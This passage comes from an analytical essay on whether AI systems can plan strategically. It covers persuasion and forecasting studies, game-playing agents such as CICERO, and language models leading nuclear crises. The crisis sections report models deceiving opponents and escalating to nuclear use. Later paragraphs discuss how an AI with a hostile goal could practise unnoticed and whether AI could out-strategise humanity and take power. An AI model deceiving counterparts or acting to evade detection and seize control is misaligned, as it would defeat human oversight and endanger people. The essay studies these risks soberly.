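| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI systems | about 13 points |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised with the AI that had beaten them and reviewed their old conversations, where they could see what it would have written at any point. Coaching produced the largest human result, but the improvement was small enough that it could be due to chance.

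The AI systems' advantage came mainly from speed. They wrote 294 words per message almost immediately, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The unrestricted AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation, and the restricted one about 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were wrong. AI therefore seems to persuade by giving people more reasons, more quickly, than a human can, and this experiment gives little support to the idea that it does so by finding an unexpectedly brilliant argument.

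The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus participants donated to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a company that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI increased donations by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

Most of these effects didn't last. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. This would matter to a strategist who needs a lasting ally, though perhaps not to one who needs a vote tomorrow.

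The conditions also favoured any persuader. Participants were paid, typically talked for 14 minutes, and heard only one side at a time. A general or a minister would have advisers and a strong reason to distrust an opponent. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that AI may have trouble reaching its intended audience, and that such long conversations are hard to arrange outside a paid study. Their experiments show superhuman performance at an important part of politics, but don't test whether AI can decide whom to persuade, of what, and when.

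### Forecasting

Every plan depends on predictions, which can eventually be checked against what happens. A common measure of their accuracy is the Brier score, the average of (p − x)², where p is the predicted probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event an 80 per cent chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

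AI systems have improved quickly at forecasting. In October 2025, the best AI model on a Forecasting Research Institute ranking scored 0.101, while superforecasters, who have exceptional forecasting records, scored 0.081 (lower is better), according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. Metaculus reports that 173 bots answered 297 scored questions in its tournament from January to April 2026. The professionals still did better, according to its *FutureEval Spring Results*.

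On 5 September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The article also cites a July analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute, which suggested that AI had matched superforecasters on a changing set of questions.

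A high position in the Cup can be misleading because many people answer only a few questions. In the spring 2026 Cup, one bot came 33rd out of 1,130 people, but also 33rd among the 54 who answered more than three quarters of the questions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such results to exhibition matches. He still thinks AI is now close to the best humans, mainly because it can do a week of human research in half an hour.

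Forecasting is slow to check but still possible to train for. Hindustan Times explains that companies can give a bot only the information available before a past event, ask for a prediction, and compare it with what happened. They can then change the instructions and have the bot try the same question again, which wouldn't work with a person who already knows the answer.

However, a planner also needs conditional forecasts, such as whether there would be a war if we moved our troops to the border. That forecast can be checked only if the troops move, while a forecast of whether there will be a war next year can eventually be checked either way. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts there expect gradual improvement and think AI is probably still behind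 the best human forecasters on these questions.

Even a correct conditional forecast may not tell a planner what a move would cause. Countries often move troops to a border when they already expect a war, so war may be more likely when troops move, even if moving them helps to prevent it. Measuring the effect from outcomes would require comparing similar situations in which leaders made different choices, and there are few of these in international politics. The opponent may also change its behaviour if it learns about the forecast. The tournament questions are mostly about events that the forecasters don't influence, so they don't test this reaction.

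### From good parts to a good plan

The results on intrusion, persuasion and forecasting weaken the argument that AI needs a verifier for whole strategies to become dangerous in a conflict. A side with much better hackers, persuaders and forecasters might win with an ordinary plan. But skilled execution can also serve a bad strategy, as Japan's 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor shows.

Pearl Harbor was too shallow for ordinary aerial torpedoes, which would have sunk into the mud. Japanese engineers added wooden fins to keep them near the surface, and pilots practised in a bay in southern Japan. This part of the plan was easy to check, and it worked. The attack sank or damaged all eight American battleships in the harbour, and Japan lost only 29 aircraft. But Japan's leaders had hoped that the United States would eventually accept a negotiated peace. Instead, the attack united Americans behind a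 war that Japan lost. More accurate torpedoes would not have helped, because Japan's leaders had chosen the wrong goal.

An AI system with a fixed final goal would still have to choose intermediate ones, such as weakening an opponent, making a deal or staying unnoticed. The consequences of those choices may take years to appear. A system can reach every intermediate goal and still end up further from the final one.

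Combining the parts is another problem. If a plan needs five independent steps and each has a 90 per cent chance of success, the whole plan has a 59 per cent chance. The steps also affect one another. An intrusion that sets off an alarm can ruin a deception that depends on trust, even if both worked in separate tests. Checking all the combinations is hard because their number grows rapidly, as the number of possibilities does in long games.

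Timing and secrecy make such checks harder to carry out. Earlier torpedo tests could not have revealed that the American aircraft carriers, which became crucial later in the war, happened to be away from Pearl Harbor on the day of the attack. Realistic rehearsals improve a plan, but they also increase the number of people who might give it away. Japan dealt with this by keeping the target secret from most of the pilots while they trained, but a planner who wants outside critics to look for weaknesses has to tell them the plan.

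A planner can avoid some of these problems by observing the opponent's response and revising the plan after each step, instead of preparing an answer to every possible reply beforehand. AI systems may be well suited to this because they read and write much faster than people. The models on AISI's ranges already have to react to whatever they find in a network, but the network doesn't respond to what they do. Speed is also less useful when the first mistake alerts the opponent to what is happening.

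## How well do AI systems plan in games, negotiation and simulated conflict?

AISI's test networks have no defenders fighting back, whereas in a game an opponent answers every move. A computer can still determine who won, so games are a good place to look for AI systems that plan better than people. Unlike Go, where the rules determine the winner, simulated nuclear crises require their designers to decide what counts as winning.

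### Go and StarCraft

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Its most famous move, the 37th of the second game, placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge. Players had long learned that playing there so early gives away too much territory, and some commentators thought the move was a mistake. AlphaGo's model of human play put the chance that a human would choose it at about 1 in 10,000. But the stone proved well placed for later fighting, and AlphaGo won the game. Move 37 was effective, unexpected and new to the opponent, so it fits the earlier definition of a creative strategy.

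AlphaGo had first learned to imitate strong human players. It then improved through self-play, or playing against copies of itself. The rules determine the winner of every game, so they act as a cheap verifier, and the copies get stronger as the system does. AlphaGo learned from the results to estimate the chance of winning from any position. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned from self-play alone and beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none.

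No verifier could check move 37 against every possible reply, so AlphaGo searched some moves ahead and relied on what it had learned from games with known winners. Verification during training can therefore produce good judgement, and even originality, in positions that nobody has checked. But all those positions came from one game with fixed rules, and AlphaGo's judgement had gaps. In the fourth game, Lee played a move to which AlphaGo had assigned about the same low probability as move 37, and AlphaGo responded badly and lost.

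StarCraft II is closer to a war, because players build armies in real time and can't see most of what the opponent is doing. In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 per cent of the ranked human players on the game's official server. Its training also started from human games. Simple self-play can cycle through the same strategies, because a strategy that beats the latest copy may lose to an older one, so DeepMind trained a league of agents, including some trained only to find weaknesses in the others. An AI system can therefore become very strong despite hidden information and an adapting opponent, as long as it can play an enormous number of games and learn who won each one.

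Self-play has a mathematical advantage in two-sided games like these, where one side's gain is the other's loss. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses each option at random a third of the time can't lose on average, however clever the opponent is. In 1928 John von Neumann proved that every finite game of this kind has a strategy with a similar guarantee, and suitable forms of self-play converge on it. A player with such a strategy doesn't need to know anything about the opponent, whereas the hardest part of planning a real conflict is predicting how particular people will react.

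### Seven players who need each other

The guarantee no longer holds when players have to cooperate. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres, and whoever controls 18 wins. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another unit's attack, including another player's, and attacks often fail without support. So players need allies, although only one of them can win.

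Experienced players often agree to a draw, because the others combine against anyone who gets close to 18, as *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) explains. Researchers then usually score a player with C_i supply centres as

score_i = C_i² / Σ_j C_j².

If four players remain with 12, 10, 8 and 4 centres, they score about 44, 31, 20 and 5 per cent. Seven equally good players would each average 14.3 per cent.

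In the "no-press" version of Diplomacy, players can't send messages, so they communicate only through their moves. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA on this version by self-play, without any human games. A player can have more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders in one turn, so DORA also had to learn which few were worth considering.

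DORA was first tested on a two-player variant of Diplomacy, with only France and Austria. It played 26 games against top human players, who could practise against it beforehand as much as they liked. Its average score was 87 per cent, or 78 per cent after a correction for luck. But a second program, trained only to beat this version of DORA, won about 90 per cent of their games. Similarly, in 2023 the amateur Go player Kellin Pelrine beat a leading Go program in 14 of 15 games with a tactic that another program had discovered. A superhuman player can therefore lose to an opponent that has had time to study it, which matters in any conflict where the other side can obtain a copy.

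DORA did much worse with seven players. One copy playing against six copies of SearchBot, an older program based on human games, scored 11 per cent, less than an equal share of about 14 per cent. But one SearchBot playing against six copies of DORA scored 1.1 per cent.

Bakhtin and colleagues attribute this to incompatible conventions. Suppose two allies want to capture a province. Either can attack while the other supports, and both arrangements work equally well, but the attack fails if both players attack or both support. Copies of DORA had settled on different habits from people. Two DORAs trained from different random starting points couldn't work together either, and one of them scored only 3 to 8 per cent among six copies of the other.

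DORA found a style of play that people don't use, and its results under the game's rules confirmed that the style worked, at least among players who shared it. It was useless among players with human habits, because a move that surprises an enemy and helps win a war can also surprise an ally and ruin a joint attack.

### Staying close to human play

The next program, Diplodocus, still learned by self-play, but with a penalty for playing unlike a human. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, had each simulated player maximise

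expected score − λ × D(π, τ),

where π is the player's own policy (the probability of each possible action), τ is a policy that imitates people, and D measures how different the two are. The number λ determines how much this difference matters. A player's probability of choosing an action a then becomes proportional to

τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ),

where Q(a) is the score that the action should lead to. Suppose people choose one move 90 per cent of the time and an alternative 10 per cent, and the alternative would gain five percentage points more. With λ = 0.1, the simulated player chooses the better move only 15 per cent of the time. With λ = 0.01, it does so 94 per cent of the time.

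Diplodocus modeled its opponents with a range of λ values, some producing very conventional play and others more calculating play. It chose its own moves with a low λ, so it could predict people fairly well without copying their mistakes.

Sixty-two people, from beginners to experts, played in a tournament of 200 games, each with one program and six humans. The table compares the results with those of an earlier test against a mixed group of programs.

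| Program | How it learned | Score against programs | Score against people | Rank among 43 regular participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play, close to human play | 28% | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play, with more freedom | 29% | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Best replies to imitated humans | 18% | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play alone | 13% | 13% | 32 |

Each program played only 50 games against people, with a standard error of 3 or 4 percentage points. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore claim only that Diplodocus plays at least at expert level, not that it is better than the best humans. Three experts who judged the games without knowing which program was which also picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest.

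The test against programs roughly predicted the results against people, so a simulator can be useful when its opponents are enough like the real ones. But Diplodocus needed a large collection of human games to simulate such opponents, and military planners have no comparable collection of wars.

### Adding conversation

In ordinary Diplomacy, players negotiate in private before every move, and nothing binds them to keep their promises. CICERO, which Meta announced in November 2022, was the first AI system to play this version at human level. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe how it combines a planner with a language model:

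1. CICERO predicts what each player will do, based on the board and on its own conversation with that player.
2. A planning algorithm adjusts these predictions by considering which moves would benefit each player, using the same kind of penalty as Diplodocus. It then chooses CICERO's own move.
3. For each conversation, CICERO selects a pair of intended moves, one for itself and one for the other player. It considers only moves that the other player might plausibly make, and picks the one that would help CICERO most.
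4. A language model trained on messages from about 40,000 human games writes a message that fits these intentions.
5. Filters reject messages that make no sense, contradict the plan or give away too much. One filter estimates how other players would react to a message and discards it if the reaction would hurt CICERO.

CICERO replans whenever it sends or receives a message. If England offers peace, CICERO may start to move its armies elsewhere, but it rejects an offer that would leave it too exposed. It estimates whether the other player would gain by breaking the promise, rather than trying to identify lies directly.

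CICERO played 40 games in an online league against 82 people who had not been told that one of the players was an AI. It averaged 25.8 per cent of the points in each seven-player game, which left its opponents an average of 12.4 per cent each. Its score was about 1.8 times an equal share of 14.3 per cent. It ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five.

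CICERO's success at Diplomacy could mean that it negotiates well or that it moves its armies well. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues tried to separate the two skills in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024). In two dozen new games with people, CICERO won nearly every time, even against top players. But the players could reliably tell that it was a machine, and it was less persuasive and less deceptive than they were.

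The researchers also ran 180 games, each between seven copies of CICERO, three of which could send messages while four stayed silent. The most useful kind of message gained a copy only about 0.2 supply centres, which could easily be chance, while playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8. But the silent copies used the same planner as the talking ones, so they probably needed messages less than people would. The games with humans are better evidence that CICERO won mainly through tactics.

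CICERO was also limited as a strategist because it chose its messages according to the moves they might lead to in the current turn, without considering how they would affect a relationship over the whole game. Each round of negotiation lasted only five minutes, so nobody could probe its promises for long. Its language model had only 2.7 billion parameters. Since later systems have been more persuasive than elite debaters, CICERO's weakness in conversation may be weak evidence about current AI.

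### Language models without a special planner

CICERO's developers built it specifically for Diplomacy, so general-purpose language models are a more direct test of whether skill carries over from other tasks. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) tested models such as GPT-4o and o1 on the game. The simplest test removed negotiation and made the other powers passive, to find out whether a model could play at all. In further tests, two to five models competed.

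*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) then introduced software that lets any language model play the full game, including negotiation, without special training. Larger models played best, but smaller ones could also play adequately. This suggests that strategic ability improves along with general ability, even without a verifier for this game in training. However, the tests rank the models only against one another, and DORA's results show that a model can come first among models and still lose badly to people.

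### Nuclear crises between language models

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Payne, who works on strategy at King's College London, moved further from a closed game. It had language models lead two imaginary nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against itself.

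Each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next action. It then announced what it would do and secretly chose its actual move. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, which ranged from complete surrender to full-scale nuclear war. Sometimes an accident made a nuclear action more extreme than the one the model had chosen, and only that model was told it was an accident.

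Some scenarios had a deadline and others did not, which made a large difference. These are the wins and losses, leaving out the three games in which a model played itself:

| Model | No deadline | Deadline | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 8–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 6–6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 4–8 |

The overall ranking is weak evidence, because a player with no advantage would win at least 8 of 12 games about 19 per cent of the time. The change in GPT-5.2 is harder to explain by luck. If its six wins had been spread at random across its 12 games, there would be about a 3 per cent chance that none fell in the four games without a deadline. But Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so other features of those scenarios could have contributed.

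At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the study's games. Full-scale nuclear war happened three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because accidents escalated less extreme choices by GPT-5.2. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. Nuclear actions made the opponent de-escalate only 25 per cent of the time.

The models also deceived each other. Claude's low-level actions matched what it had announced 84 per cent of the time, but its more extreme actions usually went further than it had announced. Its opponents had a record of earlier turns that showed this pattern, but they didn't adapt to it.

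### Did the winners plan well?

The scoring makes it hard to tell how well the models plan. After each turn, the side that took the more extreme action gains territory in proportion to the difference between the two actions. A lead of five points wins the game. Both armies suffer losses, but the scoring doesn't penalize either side for ruined cities, and the game ends in mutual destruction only if both sides choose full-scale nuclear war in the same turn. A model that keeps choosing slightly more extreme actions than its opponent will therefore tend to win.

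Payne interprets Claude's success without a deadline as support for strategist Herman Kahn's theory that the side more willing to escalate gains an advantage. But the game's rules already build in much of that theory by rewarding escalation. GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline because of its restraint, but that restraint might be excellent strategy in a real crisis, where avoiding nuclear war matters more than a disputed province. The rules also make Claude's deception hard to interpret. It may have been a clever way to build trust and then exploit it, or Claude may simply have escalated more than it planned because the game rewards escalation.

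Predictions measure skill better because they don't depend on who gets the territory. In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts were off by an average of 85 points on a scale that goes up to 1,000, and Gemini's by 149. Both could also misjudge an opponent completely. In one game with a 12-turn limit, Claude led GPT-5.2 by 3.98 points on turn 11. It interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakening resolve and predicted at most a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened an all-out nuclear attack and won.

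GPT-5.2's move resembles a creative strategy because it was unexpected and effective, but the model may not have planned the surprise. A model that becomes more aggressive when time runs out would do the same thing without deliberately building a false reputation. Payne also leaves this question open.

The models mostly used familiar ideas. They wrote about credibility, windows of opportunity and the advantages of seeming irrational, all of which strategists discussed during the Cold War. Their instructions encouraged some of this, because the models had to assess each other's credibility every turn and one leader's profile described him as unpredictable. But the models played very differently under the same instructions. Gemini treated unpredictability as a strategy in 29 per cent of its turns, and GPT-5.2 never did. The study is good evidence that language models can apply existing strategic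 ideas to a new situation, but it contains no clear equivalent of move 37.

### Escalation is not a measure of skill

Other crisis simulations measure how aggressive models are, not how well they plan. In a well-known design by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, one language model plays eight countries for 14 simulated days. Several models tended to escalate. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), which partly repeats the experiment, explains that actions such as opening peace talks score −2 and nuclear escalation scores 60, so it takes 30 offers of peace to offset one nuclear action. The score is useful for assessing the risks of AI advice in a crisis, but a country could score low either because it skilfully avoided a war or because it gave in to every demand.

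The wording of the instructions can also change the results. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, on a dispute over the sovereignty of Greenland. All eight escalated more when the instructions primed them for coercion, while emphasizing norms strongly reduced escalation. This shows that the models are easy to steer, but it provides little evidence of how well they plan.

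In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), language models and human participants responded to the same geopolitical scenarios. Both usually chose harsher actions in the second round than in the first. In political decisions, most models, like people, preferred to coordinate with other countries. On economic questions, Claude, Mistral and Qwen relied more on sanctions than people, ChatGPT and Gemini did. Payne also summarises an earlier experiment by Max Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. Resembling experts doesn't show that a model is good at strategy, because the experts may be wrong and a creative plan would have to differ from theirs.

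*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) shows the difference between behaviour and skill most clearly. Nine models each made one decision, in the last round of a ten-round conflict between two imaginary countries. Only the model's own country had nuclear weapons, and launching them would destroy the opponent and win the game with no risk of retaliation. Launching was therefore the best move under the rules, but it would be an appalling recommendation to a real government, so scoring the models by wins would rank highest those that people should trust least.

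In this experiment, several models refused to answer when researchers asked them directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. Their behaviour in a simulator is therefore uncertain evidence of what they would do if they believed the stakes were real.

### What a simulator can show about strategy

The tests differ in whom the systems played, whether they could produce new plans, and whether anyone has checked the results in another setting:

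| Test | Human opponents | New plans | Evidence from other settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | One of the world's best players | Yes, such as move 37 | None outside Go |
| AlphaStar | Ranked players of all levels | Possible, though it started from human games | None outside StarCraft |
| DORA, two players | Top players of this variant | Likely, since it learned without human games | The method failed among seven players |
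| Diplodocus | Beginners to experts | Limited by the penalty for unusual play | Tests against programs roughly predicted results against people |
| CICERO | League players, later also top players | Limited in the same way | Success in later games with new players, but none outside Diplomacy |
| Language models in Diplomacy | None in the comparisons between models | Not measured | None |
| Payne's nuclear crises | None | Mostly familiar ideas | None |
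| Other crisis simulations | Some compare choices with people's, but not who wins | Restricted where models choose from a list | None |

The systems with the best evidence of superhuman play practiced on very large numbers of games with a definite winner. The crisis simulations look more like real conflict, but they have no strong human opponents and no scoring rule that everyone would accept. Nobody can run an equivalent of Diplodocus's tournament for them, because that would require a series of real nuclear crises.

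A fixed list of actions can also hide creativity. Payne's models could surprise an opponent by their timing or by breaking a promise, but they couldn't bribe a general, recruit a third country or invent a weapon. These simulations may therefore underrate a system that is good at finding such options. Scoring rules that reward escalation may also distort results, by favoring aggressive systems.

Military war games often have an umpire decide what happens when a player makes a move the rules don't list. This allows more original plans, but it replaces the cheap verifier with the umpire's judgement. In the design by Rivera and colleagues, a language model does part of the umpire's job by describing how the world has changed after each day. A player might then succeed with a plan that merely sounds convincing to the umpire.

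Even experts can disagree about whether a surprising victory in a simulation came from good strategy or from flaws in the simulation. In 2002 the American military held a large exercise called Millennium Challenge, with the retired general Paul Van Riper commanding the enemy side. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that the Americans couldn't intercept them, then attacked first with missiles and small boats, and sank 16 American ships in the simulation. The organisers refloated the ships and later restricted what he could do. Van Riper saw this as a refusal to learn from a successful strategy. Defenders of the organisers replied that he had exploited unrealistic features of the simulation, and the exercise provided no way to settle the dispute.

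## Does success with verifiers count for or against strategic ability without them?

FunSearch's developers knew they had a record as soon as the evaluator checked the 512-point cap set, but nobody could settle whether Van Riper's victory came from good strategy. People can therefore be sure of far more AI successes in mathematics than in strategy, and this would be true even if AI systems were equally good at both.

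Suppose a system has 1,000 good new ideas in mathematics and 1,000 in strategy. If people can confirm 90 per cent of the mathematical ideas but only 1 per cent of the strategic ones, the public record will contain 900 successes in mathematics and 10 in strategy. Anyone who judged the system by this record would think it was ninety times as creative in mathematics as in strategy.

The record is lopsided for other reasons too. AlphaEvolve has no successes or failures in strategy, because it works only on problems that come with an evaluator. People also keep successful strategies secret. Britain read many of Germany's secret messages during the Second World War, and the public didn't learn about it until the 1970s.

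Because of this selection problem, the discoveries are weak evidence for strategic ability, and the absence of famous AI strategies is weak evidence against it.

### What would count as evidence

One simple hypothesis is that AI creativity is general and extends to strategic conflict. Another is that it is local and limited to tasks with cheap verifiers. The percentages in this table are invented to show how different kinds of evidence would shift the odds between these hypotheses under Bayes' rule. Each row starts from even odds, so the resulting odds are the first chance divided by the second.

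| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if creativity is general | Chance of seeing it if creativity is local | Resulting chance that creativity is general |
|---|---|---|---|
| New packings and cap sets | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| No confirmed AI masterstroke in a real conflict | 95% | 99% | 49% |
| Correct proofs of open problems, found without a proof checker | 80% | 50% | 62% |
| 12 wins in 20 unfamiliar conflict games | 18% | 1.4% | 93% |
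| 7 wins in 20 unfamiliar conflict games | 1.5% | 18% | 7% |

The packings again provide no evidence either way. The proofs count for a little more, although someone who thinks proofs are too similar to checkable mathematics could reasonably put the two chances closer together.

The last two rows describe an experiment that nobody seems to have run. Designers would invent 20 different games with hidden information, alliances and deception, and an AI system would play each one once against a team of human experts. In this example, the AI wins 60 per cent of the games on average if its creativity is general and 35 per cent if it is local. The organisers would need a rule for deciding who won, but the AI could not have practised under it, so the experiment would test strategic skill without a verifier and still give a result that everyone could check. It would not show whether skill in short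 games carries over to real conflicts.

People may overrate the discoveries because they reason from human cases, where someone who solves hard puzzles is often good at other mental work too. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, point out that this correlation holds in one species at best, so an AI's high score on an IQ test doesn't show a broad range of human-like abilities. They expect AI to combine superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns that look strange to people. They therefore conclude that an odd failure doesn't show a lack of general ability either. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot, much as humans are subject to optical illusions.

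Their argument is a reason not to assume that AI abilities go together, but it doesn't show that those abilities are unrelated. How strongly mathematical and strategic skill are correlated across AI models has to be measured. Larger language models have been found to play Diplomacy better, which suggests some connection.

### Reed's argument from practice

Reed criticises simulators as part of a larger argument that AI systems get good only at what they practise. He mainly argues against the idea that once AI can do AI research by itself, superintelligence in every other field will quickly follow. He thinks an AI improving itself in a data centre, cut off from the world, would not learn to manage a large company or become president of the United States.

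As evidence, Reed describes how AI companies now add skills by buying training environments, which are artificial tasks with a score attached. Mechanize, one of the suppliers, describes an engineer spending a week on an environment that fixes a single weakness in a leading model. Reed argues that if skills transferred easily, companies wouldn't have to work through them one at a time.

Reed says the data for such practice doesn't exist for most tasks. Code is an exception because the text on the internet is the finished work. For other tasks, people have mostly written descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning from these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He gives the example of the card game Dominion, which Claude can write convincing advice about but isn't great at playing. He adds that learning more efficiently from data wouldn't help where there is no relevant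 data.

Some data on strategic reasoning does exist. President Kennedy secretly recorded his advisers' discussions during the Cuban missile crisis, and historians have published transcripts, which include the options they rejected. A model could learn from these transcripts how experienced people think about a crisis. But such records are rare, and they don't show whether a rejected option would have worked better.

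The results on proofs also count against Reed's argument, because models did well on problems without an answer key. He could reply that the models had been trained on very similar problems. His evidence about training environments is indirect, since companies might buy them because direct training is the fastest way to improve a skill, even if some of the skill would have transferred without it.

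### Does the ability to learn transfer?

The most detailed case against this kind of argument is Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). It concedes that skills learned through reinforcement learning still transfer fairly poorly, but distinguishes a trained network from the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm mastered both games. Similarly, the human ability to learn evolved among hunters on the savanna, and people now use it for string theory.

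Forethought, a research organisation, therefore expects automated AI researchers to develop an algorithm that learns from about as few examples as a person does. The AI researchers could develop it on some digital tasks, test it on very different digital tasks and a few real-world ones, and keep changing it until it worked on all of them. Gathering the remaining data would then be quick. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their work for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience in that job.

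AlphaZero's algorithm worked in a new game but still needed a verifier there, so it is weaker evidence for strategic ability without verifiers than it first appears. People are a better example, because they learn to negotiate and lead without millions of scored attempts.

The plan for collecting data also suits ordinary jobs better than war. There may be 1,000 accountants willing to wear a camera, but very few people lead countries through nuclear crises. For very specialised roles, Forethought suggests that an AI could learn by following the one person who does the job, like an apprentice. An AI adviser to a general or a minister could learn a lot this way, though perhaps not how to do better than that person.

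Getting beyond human level is a separate difficulty. Forethought acknowledges that developers have no examples to copy that are better than anything people have produced. An AI could make them by thinking for longer or by practising on harder tasks. A proof checker can confirm that a longer attempt at a mathematical problem is better, but a model that thinks for longer about strategy may produce a better plan or just a more elaborate one, and training on the elaborate plans would reinforce its mistakes. *Human, all too human* takes a similar view of superintelligence in general, saying that AI might reach human level by learning everything people know but would need exploration and feedback from the world to go further.

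Self-driving cars show how slow such feedback can be. AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours, but the cars have taken decades. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains, drawing on a case study by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, that safety and other practical concerns limit how quickly developers can try out each new version. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, so learning can be much faster. But even a very efficient learner would find a conflict harder than driving, because other drivers aren't trying to make the car crash.

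Transformer, a publication about AI, describes this as mainly a dispute about timing. Forethought expects the lack of data to at most roughly double the period of rapid AI improvement. Sceptics think the necessary advances could take five years, 20 years or longer. Reed says superintelligence is possible, so his argument gives little support to the conclusion that AI will never have strategic ability.

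### Learning during the conflict

An AI wouldn't need to know everything beforehand if it could learn quickly enough once a conflict had begun. Reed doubts that an AI could develop this ability in isolation, because it would have no variety of real problems to test its learning on. Forethought replies that digital tasks are already extremely varied, and that AI companies can aim for learning that transfers, which evolution never did.

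Even a fast learner benefits from a failure only if it can still act on what it learned. An army that loses its first battle learns something about its enemy, but has fewer soldiers left to use the knowledge. This favours actors who can start with small, low-risk or deniable attempts. A fraudster can fail 1,000 times and still profit, while a group planning a coup usually gets one attempt. An AI with a hostile goal would be closer to the coup plotters if people shut it down after its first attempt, and closer to the fraudster if they didn't notice.

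People may also help an AI get much of its practice before any conflict. Reed thinks that AI will acquire most skills by being used throughout the economy. If so, models that negotiate contracts, manage staff and defend networks will get the experience they currently lack. Reed also mentions that Ukraine is taking advantage of its valuable data. A government with records from the front could train a military model that no isolated data centre could match. His argument is therefore most reassuring about an AI that has never left the laboratory, and less reassuring the more widely people use AI.

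However, experts may be in short supply. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds training environments, told Transformer that there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire". Red teamers attack a system to find its weaknesses, so a shortage of them would affect one of the skills most closely related to conflict.

### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect humanity to lose

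Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are much more pessimistic. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) describes intelligence as predicting the world and steering it towards chosen outcomes. In their view, a superintelligence would be better than humanity at both, in every field. The chapter on conflict is called "We'd Lose". On its companion page, *Resources for Chapter 6*, they call trying to counter, contain or keep up with such an AI "a dicey affair".

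Yudkowsky has long used chess to explain why he doesn't have to predict how a superintelligence would win. An amateur who plays a top chess program can be almost certain of losing without knowing its moves in advance. Similarly, people could be right to expect defeat by a superintelligence even if every specific story about how it wins sounds far-fetched.

The chess analogy is a good answer to anyone who demands a detailed plan of attack. But the amateur knows the chess program is stronger because it has won many games, and nobody has a comparable record for strategy against humanity. The analogy shows what would probably happen if an AI were far better at strategy than people. Reed and Forethought disagree about whether training on tasks with verifiers would produce such an AI.

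AI may develop strategic ability without verifiers because companies want it for work that resembles taking power. In a discussion of *The bullseye framework*, an essay against predictions of AI doom, a reader argues that controlling humanity has a lot in common with running a multinational company. Both require skills such as engineering, research, communication and managing large organisations. The reply is that a would-be conqueror would have to be close to the best in all these areas, which is very unlikely because hardly any human is.

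The answer depends on how closely the abilities are connected. If an AI needs five abilities and has an independent 50 per cent chance of reaching the required level in each, its chance of having all five is about 3 per cent. If a single general ability determines all five, the chance is 50 per cent. Human careers are a poor guide to whether an AI will have all five, because a person has too little time to master five professions, whereas one model can train on all of them.

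### Better than the best human groups

Terms such as "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence" don't specify which abilities would make an AI dangerous. Some people in AI safety propose a more specific threshold, the point at which AI agents are better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world. These groups are the leaders of large companies, armies and governments, together with their organisations.

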